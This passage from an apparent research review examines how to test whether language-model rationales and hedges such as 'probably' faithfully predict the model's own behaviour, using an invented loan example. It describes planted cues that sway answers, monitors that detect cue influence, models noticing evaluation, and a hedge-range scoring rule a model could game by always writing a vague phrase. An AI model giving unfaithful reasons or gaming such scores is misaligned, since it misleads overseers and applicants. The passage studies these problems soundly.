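| Settled by a coin (calculated) | 67% | 81% |
| Counted as wrong (calculated) | 47% | 70% |

The gap between the two tasks is 9 points when these inputs are dropped and 23 when they count as wrong. Dropping them shows how often the rationale is right when it implies an answer, while counting them as wrong shows how often someone could have relied on it to get the right answer.

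Dropping inputs can also leave the vaguest rationales out of the average. If a rationale implies no answer to any of the new questions, $|C^*|$ is zero and its precision is undefined. Unless the tester assigns it a score, the average covers only the rationales that were clear enough to test.

Deciding first which inputs a rationale covers makes it easier to choose which ones to count. A question about chopsticks is irrelevant to a rationale about eating meat, so the tester can fairly leave it out. But suppose the tester has already decided that the loan rationale should cover this applicant at incomes from 40,000 to 70,000. If the simulator can't tell what would happen at 48,000, the rationale has failed on an input it was meant to cover, and that input should stay in the denominator.

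### Whom the loan reason is about

The second half of the loan model's sentence is about one person, since it predicts what would happen if "she" had a higher income. If the reason covers only this applicant at other incomes, the three results with raised incomes are relevant and the result with a permanent job isn't. The permanent-job result is also irrelevant if the reason covers only contract workers with low incomes. If the reason covers everyone with a low income, that result is a counterexample to the universal reading.

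The table can't confirm either of the wider claims, because all six versions of the application describe one woman. To test the claim about contract workers, the tester would need applications from other contract workers with different loans, ages and occupations. Testing the claim about everyone would require a sample of the bank's real applicants, with separate results for contract and permanent workers.

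The applicant needs only the narrow class, since she wants to know what would change her own result. But if the bank tells its regulator that income drives its refusals, it is making a claim about all its applicants, and her six applications are almost no evidence for that.

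## Making the test inputs, and keeping them natural

After a tester decides which applications a reason covers, someone has to write or find them. For the loan table, changing one number or a couple of words at a time was enough. Tests with longer texts and thousands of rationales need a more systematic method, but each of the usual methods can produce inputs that make a rationale look better or worse than it is. The table below applies each method to the line "She does contract work and asks for a loan of 20,000."

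| Method | Possible new input | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random word insertion | "She does purple contract work and asks for a loan of 20,000." | The word is irrelevant or makes nonsense |
| Planted cue | The same line, plus a note that a senior loan officer would approve | The test covers only the influence of the note |
| Edit by a language model | "She has a permanent job and asks for a loan of 20,000." | Other details change, or no longer fit |
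| Rule-based change of wording | "She does contract work and asks for an advance of 20,000." | The new word changes the meaning |
| Real neighbor | Another applicant's record, with a permanent job and an income of 48,000 | Several details differ at once |

### Insertions, cues and edits

In a method that Pepa Atanasova and colleagues used in 2023, a program inserts a random word before an adjective or verb in the input. If the answer changes, the tester checks whether the new rationale mentions the word. A language model can screen out sentences that don't make sense, but Mayne and colleagues point out that this screening is fallible and that random words are often too unimportant to affect the answer.

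A planted cue is more likely to have an effect. Hase and Potts put the programmer's comment "correct answer, do not show to LLM" beside one option of a multiple-choice question. On a question about the Sun's pull on Mars, gpt-oss-120b chose the wrong option when the comment was beside it and the right option when the comment was absent. The question without the cue is the counterfactual input. This method works only on models that cues affect, and Mayne and colleagues note that cues increasingly fail to affect the newest models.

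Language models can write more varied inputs. Hase and Potts gave a language model six worked examples and asked it for questions that would reveal whether the target model's answers were consistent with its stated reasoning and whether that reasoning was complete. In one example, a question about which organisms grow back first after a forest fire is changed to ask which appear last. Each new question had to make sense on its own and have one clearly best answer.

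A model that edits one detail can fail to update others that depend on it. When Mayne and colleagues used Matton and colleagues' method, which changes one concept at a time, on their own data, some of the edited inputs made little sense. An employee became an executive but still earned less than $3,000 a month. A cancer patient in her sixties became one in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In a traffic dilemma, the car now hit a concrete barrier and killed the pedestrians, while the people inside it survived.

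### When the input is strange

Suppose the loan model approves the woman who does "purple contract work". Her income hasn't changed, so its rationale predicted a refusal, and the prediction has failed. But the model may have changed its answer only because the phrase is nonsense. This problem is called distribution shift, where the test inputs differ in kind from the data the model learned from.

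Some explanations of a text classifier's output pick out the most important words in the input. The usual test of such an explanation is to delete or mask those words and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Hooker and colleagues objected that the fall could come either from the missing information or from how unnatural the altered text is. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

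Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, the tester's replacement of some words clearly caused the prediction to change. Asking how the model would have answered if it had seen such texts in training means asking about a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned. For example, a classifier might learn from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with a mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data. The classifier still gives an answer, but that answer depends largely on accidents such as its random starting values. An explanation based on this test therefore misleads people, even though the test measured the classifier's behavior correctly.

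Hase and colleagues didn't study written rationales, but both arguments apply to them. The loan model does treat the purple application differently, and a full account of its behavior would include that. But nobody who read "her income is rather low for the amount" would take it to cover nonsense applications. The failed prediction therefore counts against the rationale only if the tester includes garbled applications in the input class. A bank that scans handwritten forms might have good reason to include them.

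As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on damaged texts as well. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the text. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the classifiers became much more robust to missing words. This doesn't help an outside tester, who usually can't retrain the target model. Even if the tester could, the retrained model would not be the one the bank uses.

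An easier safeguard is to insert other irrelevant words in the same place, as a control, and count how often the answer changes. If "wooden contract work" and "northern contract work" also turn refusals into approvals, the oddness of the phrase is the likely cause. Outsiders rarely know what was in a language model's training data, so they can't check whether an input falls outside it. They can only judge whether the input looks like something the model would receive in use.

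### Too close, too odd or too far

Mayne and colleagues describe three pitfalls in choosing inputs. A change to a single concept may be too small to show how factors work together. An irrelevant or incoherent change produces the strange inputs described above. If the new input differs too much from the original, the simulator needs knowledge that the rationale doesn't contain.

They illustrate the problem of distance with a case from Chen and colleagues. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. As with the pigs and chopsticks, the answer depends on a fact outside the rationale, here what the target model believes a dollar bill weighs. (It weighs about 1 gram.)

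To avoid all three pitfalls, Mayne and colleagues paired each record with near neighbors, which are records from existing datasets that differ from it in at most two features. They chose a mixed group of neighbors for each record by alternately adding one with the same correct answer as the original and one with a different correct answer. A fixed template then turned each record into a description.

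The executive on an entry-level salary can't appear in such a test unless the dataset contains one. But the inputs are not entirely natural. Only five of the seven datasets contain records that someone collected; the employee records are synthetic, and a program generated the traffic dilemmas. Balancing the correct answers also changes the mix of inputs. Similar people often have similar outcomes, so choosing neighbors with different correct answers probably makes the target model change its answer more often than choosing neighbors at random would. Mayne and colleagues also saw occasional signs that a model had recognized it was being evaluated.

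The method's main limitation is its narrow range. It needs a table with many similar records, and the main results cover only questions with two possible answers. A loan form fits, but a letter in which an applicant explains her circumstances has no columns to compare. The tester also can't vary anything missing from the dataset.

Mayne and colleagues tried one way to avoid this problem with a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a professor and a truck driver are raising money for a community center. The truck driver asks for advice, the professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model has to decide who is incompetent. gpt-oss-120b wrote the new inputs, using a version of Matton and colleagues' method with an added instruction to keep them possible.

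The rationales helped much less than before. The normalized gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main datasets. The cause may be the topic, since gains were also low on the traffic dilemmas, or it may be the edited inputs. Both changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Comparing edited versions of the medical or income records with the real neighbors would be a better test of how much naturalness matters.

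### When an edit changes two things

Allowing two differences includes combinations that single edits miss, but makes failures and successes harder to interpret. Suppose the bank's records include a neighbor of the loan applicant with an income of 48,000 and a permanent job, and the model usually approves him. The rationale gave low income as the reason for rejection, so this approval looks like a success for the rationale.

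The single edits in the loan table show why an approval after both changes may not support the rationale. With only the higher income, the model still declines 60% of the time. With only the permanent job, it declines 40% of the time, so the job would usually have been enough. The tester counts the approval in the rationale's favor, but would not have done so after looking at the two changes separately.

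To separate two factors, the tester needs four versions of the application: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the factors interact, or the original refusal rate was too low to fall by that sum. The loan model declines the original 90% of the time, so no combination of edits can lower that rate by more than 90 points. The number of versions doubles with each added factor, reaching 1,024 for ten factors, and a real dataset will seldom contain them all.

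With many pairs, the tester can at least see which changes tend to accompany failures. Mayne and colleagues compared how often all five simulators were wrong when a feature differed between the two records and when it didn't. For predictions of breast cancer recurrence, all five were wrong 1.83 times as often when the records differed in radiation therapy as when they didn't. In the income data, the ratios for sex, race and age were all close to 1. These ratios show which features to investigate, but they don't prove that the rationales misreported the influence of radiation therapy, because records that differ in it may also differ in other ways.

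### Changing the wording by rule

Hong and Roth tested whether the type of edit affects how useful rationales appear. They kept the rationales fixed and compared questions from three language models with four controlled changes. The changes draw on Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

| Change | Procedure | Example from the paper |
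|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip | GPT-4 adds a condition meant to reverse the answer | Would Mount Fuji still rise above the Sea of Japan if sea levels were 4,000 meters higher? |
| Lexical substitution | A synonym or broader term from the dictionary database WordNet replaces the key term | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? (originally "a car") |
| Scalar adjustment | A stronger or weaker word from a handmade list replaces a word such as "all" | "Do some birds fly?" |
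| Contextualization | One or two facts from the dataset precede the question | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" |

Rules make an edit repeatable, but they don't guarantee that it does what its name suggests. For example, "sports car" is neither a synonym for "car" nor a broader term, and a cheetah is less likely to beat a sports car than an ordinary car. Swapping in a synonym should rarely change the answer, but the answer changed on at least 40% of the lexical substitutions. Either many of the new words changed the meaning of the question, or the target models changed their answers because of the odd wording.

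The best type of edit depended on the simulator. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker simulator, lexical substitution produced the largest gain in four of six combinations of target model and rationale type, and presupposition flips also did well. For GPT-4.1, scalar adjustment was among the best and most stable, and presupposition flips were strong in all but one combination.

The figures for lexical substitution need some caution. One entry gives GPT-3.5 Turbo an accuracy of 35.8%, but the model made a prediction in only 33.2% of cases. Because abstentions counted as wrong, its accuracy could not have exceeded 33.2%.

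When facts were added, GPT-4.1 had little room to improve, because it already predicted 62.7% of the answers correctly without a rationale, compared with 40.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The target model changed its answer on only about 35% of these questions, so a simulator that always repeated the first answer would have been right about 65% of the time.

The student volunteers showed a different pattern again:

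| Type of new question | Volunteers' accuracy without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% |

Contextualization helped people most, and it left GPT-4.1 little to gain. But each row covers only 100 guesses, so the largest gain is six more correct answers. How well people predicted the model depended far more on the type of question (the rows) than on whether they had the rationale (the columns).

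The 36% for presupposition flips is worse than guessing. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. People may have accepted such conditions and expected the answer to reverse, while the model kept its original answer. If so, the result reflects how the model handles far-fetched conditions more than it reflects the model's rationales.

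Hong and Roth conclude that the design of the questions is part of the evaluation and not a neutral choice, and their results support this. They also suggest that the types of edit with larger gains make a more informative test, which is harder to accept. A large gain shows that there was room for the rationale to help, but it can also come from questions on which the simulator would otherwise abstain. Choosing inputs because they produce a large gain also biases the result in the rationale's favor.

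### Choosing inputs that surprise the simulator

Testers can also influence the result by discarding some inputs after making them. Hase and Potts did this when they trained models to write more faithful chains of thought. Their method rewards a chain of thought if a simulator, after reading it, correctly predicts the target model's answer to a counterfactual input. If the prediction is wrong, a language model rewrites the chain of thought until the simulator gets it right or ten attempts have failed. They then train the target model on the successful versions.

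They ran this separately on planted cues and on generic questions written by a language model. Training raised the score by about 35 points with cues and about 2 points with generic questions. The contrast is striking, but the two figures measure different things. The score for generic questions is plain accuracy. For cues, the simulator acts as a monitor that has to detect whether the cue changed the answer, and its score is the G-mean:

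$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. Hase and Potts use G-mean because accuracy can look high when cues rarely change answers. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a monitor that never reports influence is right 84% of the time, but its G-mean is 0.

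The same improvement can look much larger in G-mean than in accuracy. Suppose that, at that 16% rate, a monitor with no false alarms goes from detecting 25% of the influenced answers to detecting 81%. Its G-mean rises 40 points, from 50% to 90%, but its accuracy rises only 9, from 88% to 97%. Training probably worked better for cues, since on one dataset the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87% with few false alarms. But it would be wrong to conclude that it worked 17 times better.

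The generic questions were also unusual, because Hase and Potts generated up to ten candidates for each original, looking for one on which the target model and the simulator gave different answers. On such a question, the simulator has to use the rationale to predict the target model's answer, because its own answer is different. Choosing questions this way also changes what the score means. In an invented test of 1,000 questions, for example, the simulator without the rationale answers each question itself and disagrees with the target model on 100 of them.

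| Invented example | All 1,000 questions | Only the 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the rationale | 900 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| Wrong predictions that the rationale corrects | 30 | 30 |
| Right predictions that the rationale spoils | 18 | 0 |
| Right with the rationale | 912 (91.2%) | 30 (30%) |

The rationale is equally good in both columns, but the gain is 1.2 points in one and 30 in the other. The second column also hides all the harm, because a rationale can only spoil a prediction that was right without it, and that column has no such predictions. A score on selected disagreements measures how well rationales explain surprising behavior, which is often what people most want explained, but not how much rationales help on ordinary inputs.

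The selection in the real experiment was milder. The simulator also had the target model's first answer, and before training it typically predicted about 75% of the answers correctly. But selection can still distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Some disagreements occur because the target model is uncertain and gave an unusual answer. If training shifts those answers toward the simulator's predictions, accuracy rises even if the rationales are no better.

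Something like this may have happened on two of the four datasets with small gains, one on everyday ethics and one on law. On those two, the simulator's accuracy also rose when it couldn't read the chain of thought, so the improvement came from changed answers. On the other two, the advantage of reading the chain of thought grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, disagreements were hard to find and training produced no gain.

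Hong and Roth selected questions in the opposite direction. They prompted the language model to write a follow-up question to which it could "confidently guess" the target model's answer, which favors questions whose answers follow from the first one. Testing the same rationales with these questions and with Hase and Potts's filter could lead to very different conclusions.

The direction of an edit can matter as much. In their main experiments, Hase and Potts put the cue in the original question and removed it for the counterfactual. When they did the reverse, the target model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and its rationale was no help if it discussed a code comment and the new question cited a professor. The loan model has the same problem if the tester adds an unpaid court fine to the application. A rationale can reasonably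 cover the details the model was given, but not everything someone might add later.

### What artificial inputs are good for

In real data many things vary together, which is a weakness that artificial inputs don't have. Executives usually earn more than junior staff, so a dataset may contain no low-paid executives. Mayne and colleagues reject the executive on less than $3,000 a month as unrealistic, but a tester needs that record to find out whether the model responds to rank or to pay. Similarly, if most of the bank's contract workers have low incomes, its real applications will hardly show whether contract work or low income leads to refusals.

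Artificial inputs can isolate one cause. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders of two candidates for a nursing job, nothing else changed, so a consistent change in the answers could only come from gender. Planted cues can also isolate a cause. The cues that Hase and Potts used in training changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, while two runs of the same question without a cue differed only 4% of the time. Most of those changes must therefore come from the cue, so the tester knows something that a faithful rationale should mention, which nobody knows when the inputs are real records.

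Results with one kind of artificial input may not hold for others. Hase and Potts call their cues somewhat artificial, and they saw no transfer between training on cues and training on generic questions. When they trained Qwen3-235B on cues against an option, the monitor's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option. A model that has learned to say "I chose B because the professor suggested it" may still not mention why it rejected A.

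Real applications are the right inputs if the bank wants to know how often the model's reasons would mislead next year's applicants. To learn whether the woman's contract or her income led to the refusal, the tester has to edit her application. Before running the edited versions through the model, the tester should ask a loan officer whether the bank could plausibly receive each one.

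## Turning hedged words into probabilities

Once the test applications are ready, the tester must work out what the rationale predicts for each one. The loan model wrote that the applicant "would probably be approved" with a higher income. If it then approves her in 12 of 30 runs, the tester can't tell whether this counts for or against the rationale without first assigning a probability to "probably".

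### How widely people differ

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled a March 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds this meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

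Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and Kent listed "might", "may" and "perhaps" as synonyms for it, so his scheme assigns no probability to "she might be approved".

"Probably" is one of the easier hedges to turn into a probability. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reproduces figures from a recent survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which the median for "probably" was 70% and the middle half of the answers ran from 60% to 75%.

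Official definitions only partly change how people interpret hedged words. The UN's climate panel (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability above 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and give the lowest and highest probability each could have been meant to convey. Only 7.7% of readers without the definitions gave a range for "likely" that was entirely above 66%, compared with 16.4% of those who could open a table of definitions at any time. This is a strict test, since most of the other ranges overlapped the official one, but readers' single best estimates were also closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same shift toward 50% in a later study with almost 11,000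 responses in 17 languages. Printing the range beside the word each time worked better than a separate table.

One person's use of a hedged word is vague too. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, asked whether a curve could represent such a word. The curve equals 1 for probabilities the word definitely fits, 0 for those it doesn't fit at all, and something in between for those it fits to some degree. For one reader, "probably" might fit 75% fully and 55% only partly. A curve describes the word better than a single number does, but a tester who wants a verdict still has to choose the minimum fit to accept.

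### What language models take the words to mean

When a language model acts as the reader or simulator, how it interprets "probably" matters too. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 respondents. GPT-3.5 differed reliably from people on 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the respondents' median.

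Newer models come closer to human usage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but mostly gave somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. The human average is misleading, because people tend to split between taking "possible" to mean almost no chance and taking it to mean about even.

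Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave it a probability, asked for a word that fit, and then asked in a separate query what probability the word stood for. The two probabilities differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse.

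Asking for an explanation usually made a model's probabilities steadier, but not always. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b, one of the five models that Mayne and colleagues used as simulators, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. It had judged how likely the prompt's text was to occur instead of what the phrase means. A tester can quickly catch such errors by asking the simulator what probability it gives each phrase before the test starts.

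### Whether hedges follow the model's own answers

Knowing what a model takes "probably" to mean doesn't show that it uses the word that way. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared a model's hedges with how consistently it gives the same answer. *MetaFaith* (2025) sets out the score for a response that makes $N$ assertions:

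$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Here $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is how certain the wording of assertion $A_n$ sounds, from 0 to 1, and $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the share of further samples that don't contradict it. Suppose a model writes that Obama was "possibly born in 1961", which sounds about 50% certain, but 95% of its other answers agree on 1961. The gap between the two is 0.45, so the score is 1 minus 0.45, or 0.55.

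A model that is nearly always consistent could score well by never hedging. Researchers therefore give each level of consistency equal weight when they average the scores. A model whose wording was unrelated to its consistency would then score 0.5. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Those scores are based on what people mean by each hedge, but a model may use hedges differently. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agree, and a reader who knew this could still infer the model's consistency from the word. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's consistency over all the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict its consistency in new sentences. The predictions were off by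 8 to 16 points, depending on the model, for new questions from the same dataset, and by 12 to 29 points for other datasets.

The ranking of hedges also varied between datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of only 0.27. The correlation was 0.88 when the absence of a hedge was counted as one more hedge, as Liu and Cohan had done, so most of the consistency between tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Their prompt told the models to hedge, however, so the models may not otherwise have used some of these hedges.

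These studies compare a model's hedge about an answer with how often the model repeats that answer. The "probably" in the loan rationale is instead about applications the model hasn't seen yet, and none of these studies measured whether hedges of that kind are accurate.

### Varying answers, unsure reasons and polite habit

The loan model's "probably" could mean at least three things. One is that its answers vary between runs, and this is the only one of the three that directly predicts a rate. If the model would approve the applicant at some higher income in 70% of runs, the tester should see about 21 approvals in 30 runs.

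The hedge could instead express uncertainty about why the model declined her. It might mean a 70% chance that her income was the reason and a 30% chance that something else was. If income was the reason, the higher income might lead to approval in all 30 runs, and if not, in none. Neither result is close to 21 approvals, but both are consistent with this reading. To check the 70%, the tester has to collect many rationales with the same hedge and count how often the stated reason is right. Running each application only once would not distinguish the two readings, because a single run has a 70% chance of approval under both.

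The wording sometimes indicates what the doubt is about. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain" suggest different sources of doubt. By the same logic, "I think her income was the reason" expresses doubt about the reason, while "she would probably be approved" seems to express doubt about the outcome. But a model's choice between such phrases may not reflect this difference.

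"Probably" could also be a polite habit, in which case it predicts nothing. Tang and colleagues mention that people use such words partly for politeness. Liu and Cohan suspect that models use some hedges automatically, because hedges that usually accompany consistent answers also appear in cases where the wording and the consistency don't match. A tester can check for this by collecting many loan rationales, with and without "probably", and comparing approval rates at the incomes they refer to. If the rates are the same for both groups, the word carries no information about them.

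### Scoring "probably"

Suppose the tester decides that "probably" describes a rate and sets it at 70%. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good such a forecast is. For each run, the tester subtracts the forecast from the outcome, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all runs, and lower is better. If the forecast is $q$ and the model approves in a share $p$ of runs, the expected score is

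$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the forecaster's error. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the randomness of the model's answers, which no forecast can remove. Because only the error depends on $q$, the expected score is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the tester averaged absolute differences instead of squared ones, a forecaster who believed an event had an 80% chance would expect a score of 0.32 for reporting 80% and a better score, 0.20, for reporting 100%. This would reward a model for leaving out its hedges.

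The table applies the Brier score to the loan results. It includes a version in which the model wrote "might" instead of "probably". For "might", it uses the human and model averages for "possible", which Kent treated as a synonym.

| Income (invented data) | Approved | "Probably" as 70% | "Might" as 37% | "Might" as 51% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 20% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
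| 48,000 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Read as a probability, "probably" scores worse than a constant forecast of 50% at incomes of 38,000 and 48,000, but better at 64,000. If all three incomes count equally, its average score is 0.30, which is worse overall. Whether the rationale beats the constant forecast therefore depends on which incomes count as "a higher income".

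The exact number for "probably" matters much less. With Kent's 75%, the scores are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.16. Any forecast above 50% scores worse than the coin toss at the two lower incomes and better at the highest, so a tester who chose 65% and one who chose 75% would agree on every comparison in the column.

"Might" is different because its possible meanings fall on both sides of 50%, so the number a tester assigns to it can reverse the result. Read as 37%, it does better than a coin toss at the two lower incomes and worse at 64,000, the reverse of the pattern for "probably". Read as 51%, it hardly differs from a coin toss at any of the incomes.

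"Tends to" doesn't appear in Kent's table or among the 11 expressions that Petridis and colleagues tested. It describes how often something happens without specifying what to count. "The model tends to decline low incomes" could mean that it declines each low-income applicant in most runs, or that it always declines most of them and always approves the rest. If the tester sets "tends to" at 70%, both patterns could produce refusals in 70% of all runs, and forecasting 70% for every run would get the same average Brier score of 0.21. To distinguish the two patterns, the tester has to check each applicant's refusal rate separately.

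### Where the number comes from

A fixed table is the simplest source of probabilities. It gives a hedged word the same probability in every rationale, and the tester can publish it before the test. But the result can depend on how a reader rephrases the claim. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the median for "unlikely" was 20%. If the reader changes "she would probably be approved" to "she would be unlikely to be declined", the forecast for approval rises from 70% to 80%, even though the loan model can only approve or decline, so "not declined" means "approved". The tester should look up the word that the target model used.

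*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a hedge as a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the probabilities from 0 to 1. This represents disagreement between readers better than a single number does. For one run, though, only the curve's average affects the expected Brier score. Its width becomes useful when the tester compares the curve with a rate from many runs.

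A simulator can give a different probability for each application, which also deals with the vagueness of "higher". Suppose it reads the rationale and predicts a 40% chance of approval at an income of 38,000, 60% at 48,000 and 80% at 64,000. Its expected scores are 0.20, 0.28 and 0.16, an average of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the fixed 70%. But the improvement may come from the simulator's existing knowledge of lending rather than the rationale, so the tester again needs a baseline.

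The simulator's beliefs can also affect how it reads the hedge. Petridis and colleagues describe work by Catarina Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement the models believed. People did this much less. A simulator that expects banks to approve anyone with an income of 64,000 may therefore take "probably" to mean 85% in a statement that a bank will probably approve such an applicant.

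The tester could also ask the target model what probability it meant by "probably". This tests whether the model can predict its own behavior, but the answer is a new claim and may not match what the word expressed in the original rationale. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Tanneru and colleagues in which models almost always gave near-maximal confidence, whether or not they were right. If the loan model answered 95%, its expected scores would be 0.72, 0.54 and 0.18.

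The applicant saw only the word, so a test of whether the rationale misleads people like her should take the number from a survey of people, and 70% is a reasonable choice. A bank that wants to know how well the model can forecast its own decisions should get the number from the model.

### Why a wide range is too safe

Many testers would rather give each hedge a range. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) does this with ranges from psycholinguistic studies. A range reflects the word's vagueness, but it can make a claim nearly impossible to refute. Suppose the loan model had written that a higher income gave "a serious possibility" of approval. Kent's colleagues took that phrase to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The approval rates of 20%, 40% and 80% all fall in that range, so the rationale would pass at every income. With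 "probably", which Kent defined as 63% to 87%, it would pass only at an income of 64,000.

If passing were all that counted, a model could learn to write "a serious possibility" every time. The remedy is to reward sharpness, meaning how narrow a range is or how far a single forecast is from 50%. The Brier score rewards sharpness in single forecasts when they are accurate. Someone who turned "a serious possibility" into its midpoint of 50% would get 0.25 at every income, while accurate forecasts of 20%, 40% and 80% would average 0.19, a better score.

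For ranges, statisticians use the interval score. It starts with the width of the range and adds a penalty if the result falls outside:

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance outside the range}$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range, and $\alpha$ is the share of results that should fall outside it. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the penalty is 4 points for every point by which a result falls outside the range. Lower scores are again better.

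| Range for the approval rate | 38,000 (20% approved) | 48,000 (40% approved) | 64,000 (80% approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A serious possibility", 20% to 80% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| "Probable" in Kent's table, 63% to 87% | 196 | 116 | 24 |
| "Probably", middle half of the survey, 60% to 75% | 175 | 95 | 35 |

The vague phrase never fails, but its width adds a 60-point penalty every time. "Probably" scores much better than that when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. The survey's range narrowly misses the 80% at 64,000. A pass-or-fail test would treat this like any other failure, but the interval score adds only 20 points for the miss, leaving the total well below 60.

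Budescu recommends that climate scientists print a probability range next to every hedge and narrow it when the evidence allows. The range for "likely", for instance, might narrow from 60–85% to 65–75%. A model that did the same could improve its interval score, but only if its actual approval rates usually fell inside the narrower range.

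## From "mentioned or not" to how much a factor matters

In the loan rationale, "probably" describes how often the model would approve the applicant, and "mainly" describes how much her income matters compared with everything else. Testing "mainly" requires measuring how far each factor moves the answer and comparing that with the weight the rationale gives that factor. The earliest tests recorded only whether a factor changed the answer and whether the rationale mentioned it.

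### The insertion test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) trained small models to label a text and explain the label, then looked for words that would change the label when added to the text. Given a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, one model judged that the sentence "A tall person in a suit" might or might not be true. When the sentence said "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person." This explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

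A model failed on an input if any word tried on it changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention that word. The highest failure rates were 37% on such sentence pairs, 52% on spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59% on common-sense questions. Atanasova and colleagues warn against treating these as overall rates of unfaithfulness, partly because they depend on how thoroughly the tester searches. For the model that failed on 37% of the sentence pairs, random adjectives and adverbs alone produced failures on 20%, and words chosen by a trained editing model did so on 27%. Trying more words would probably have raised the total.

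*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still used the test, with 20 insertions per input. But in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Heess and colleagues had already pointed out two faults in it.

One limitation is that the test counts a word as influential only if it changes the answer. A word that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% counts, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. In the loan example, an income of 48,000 cuts refusals from 90% to 60%, but the test would record no influence because the model still usually refuses.

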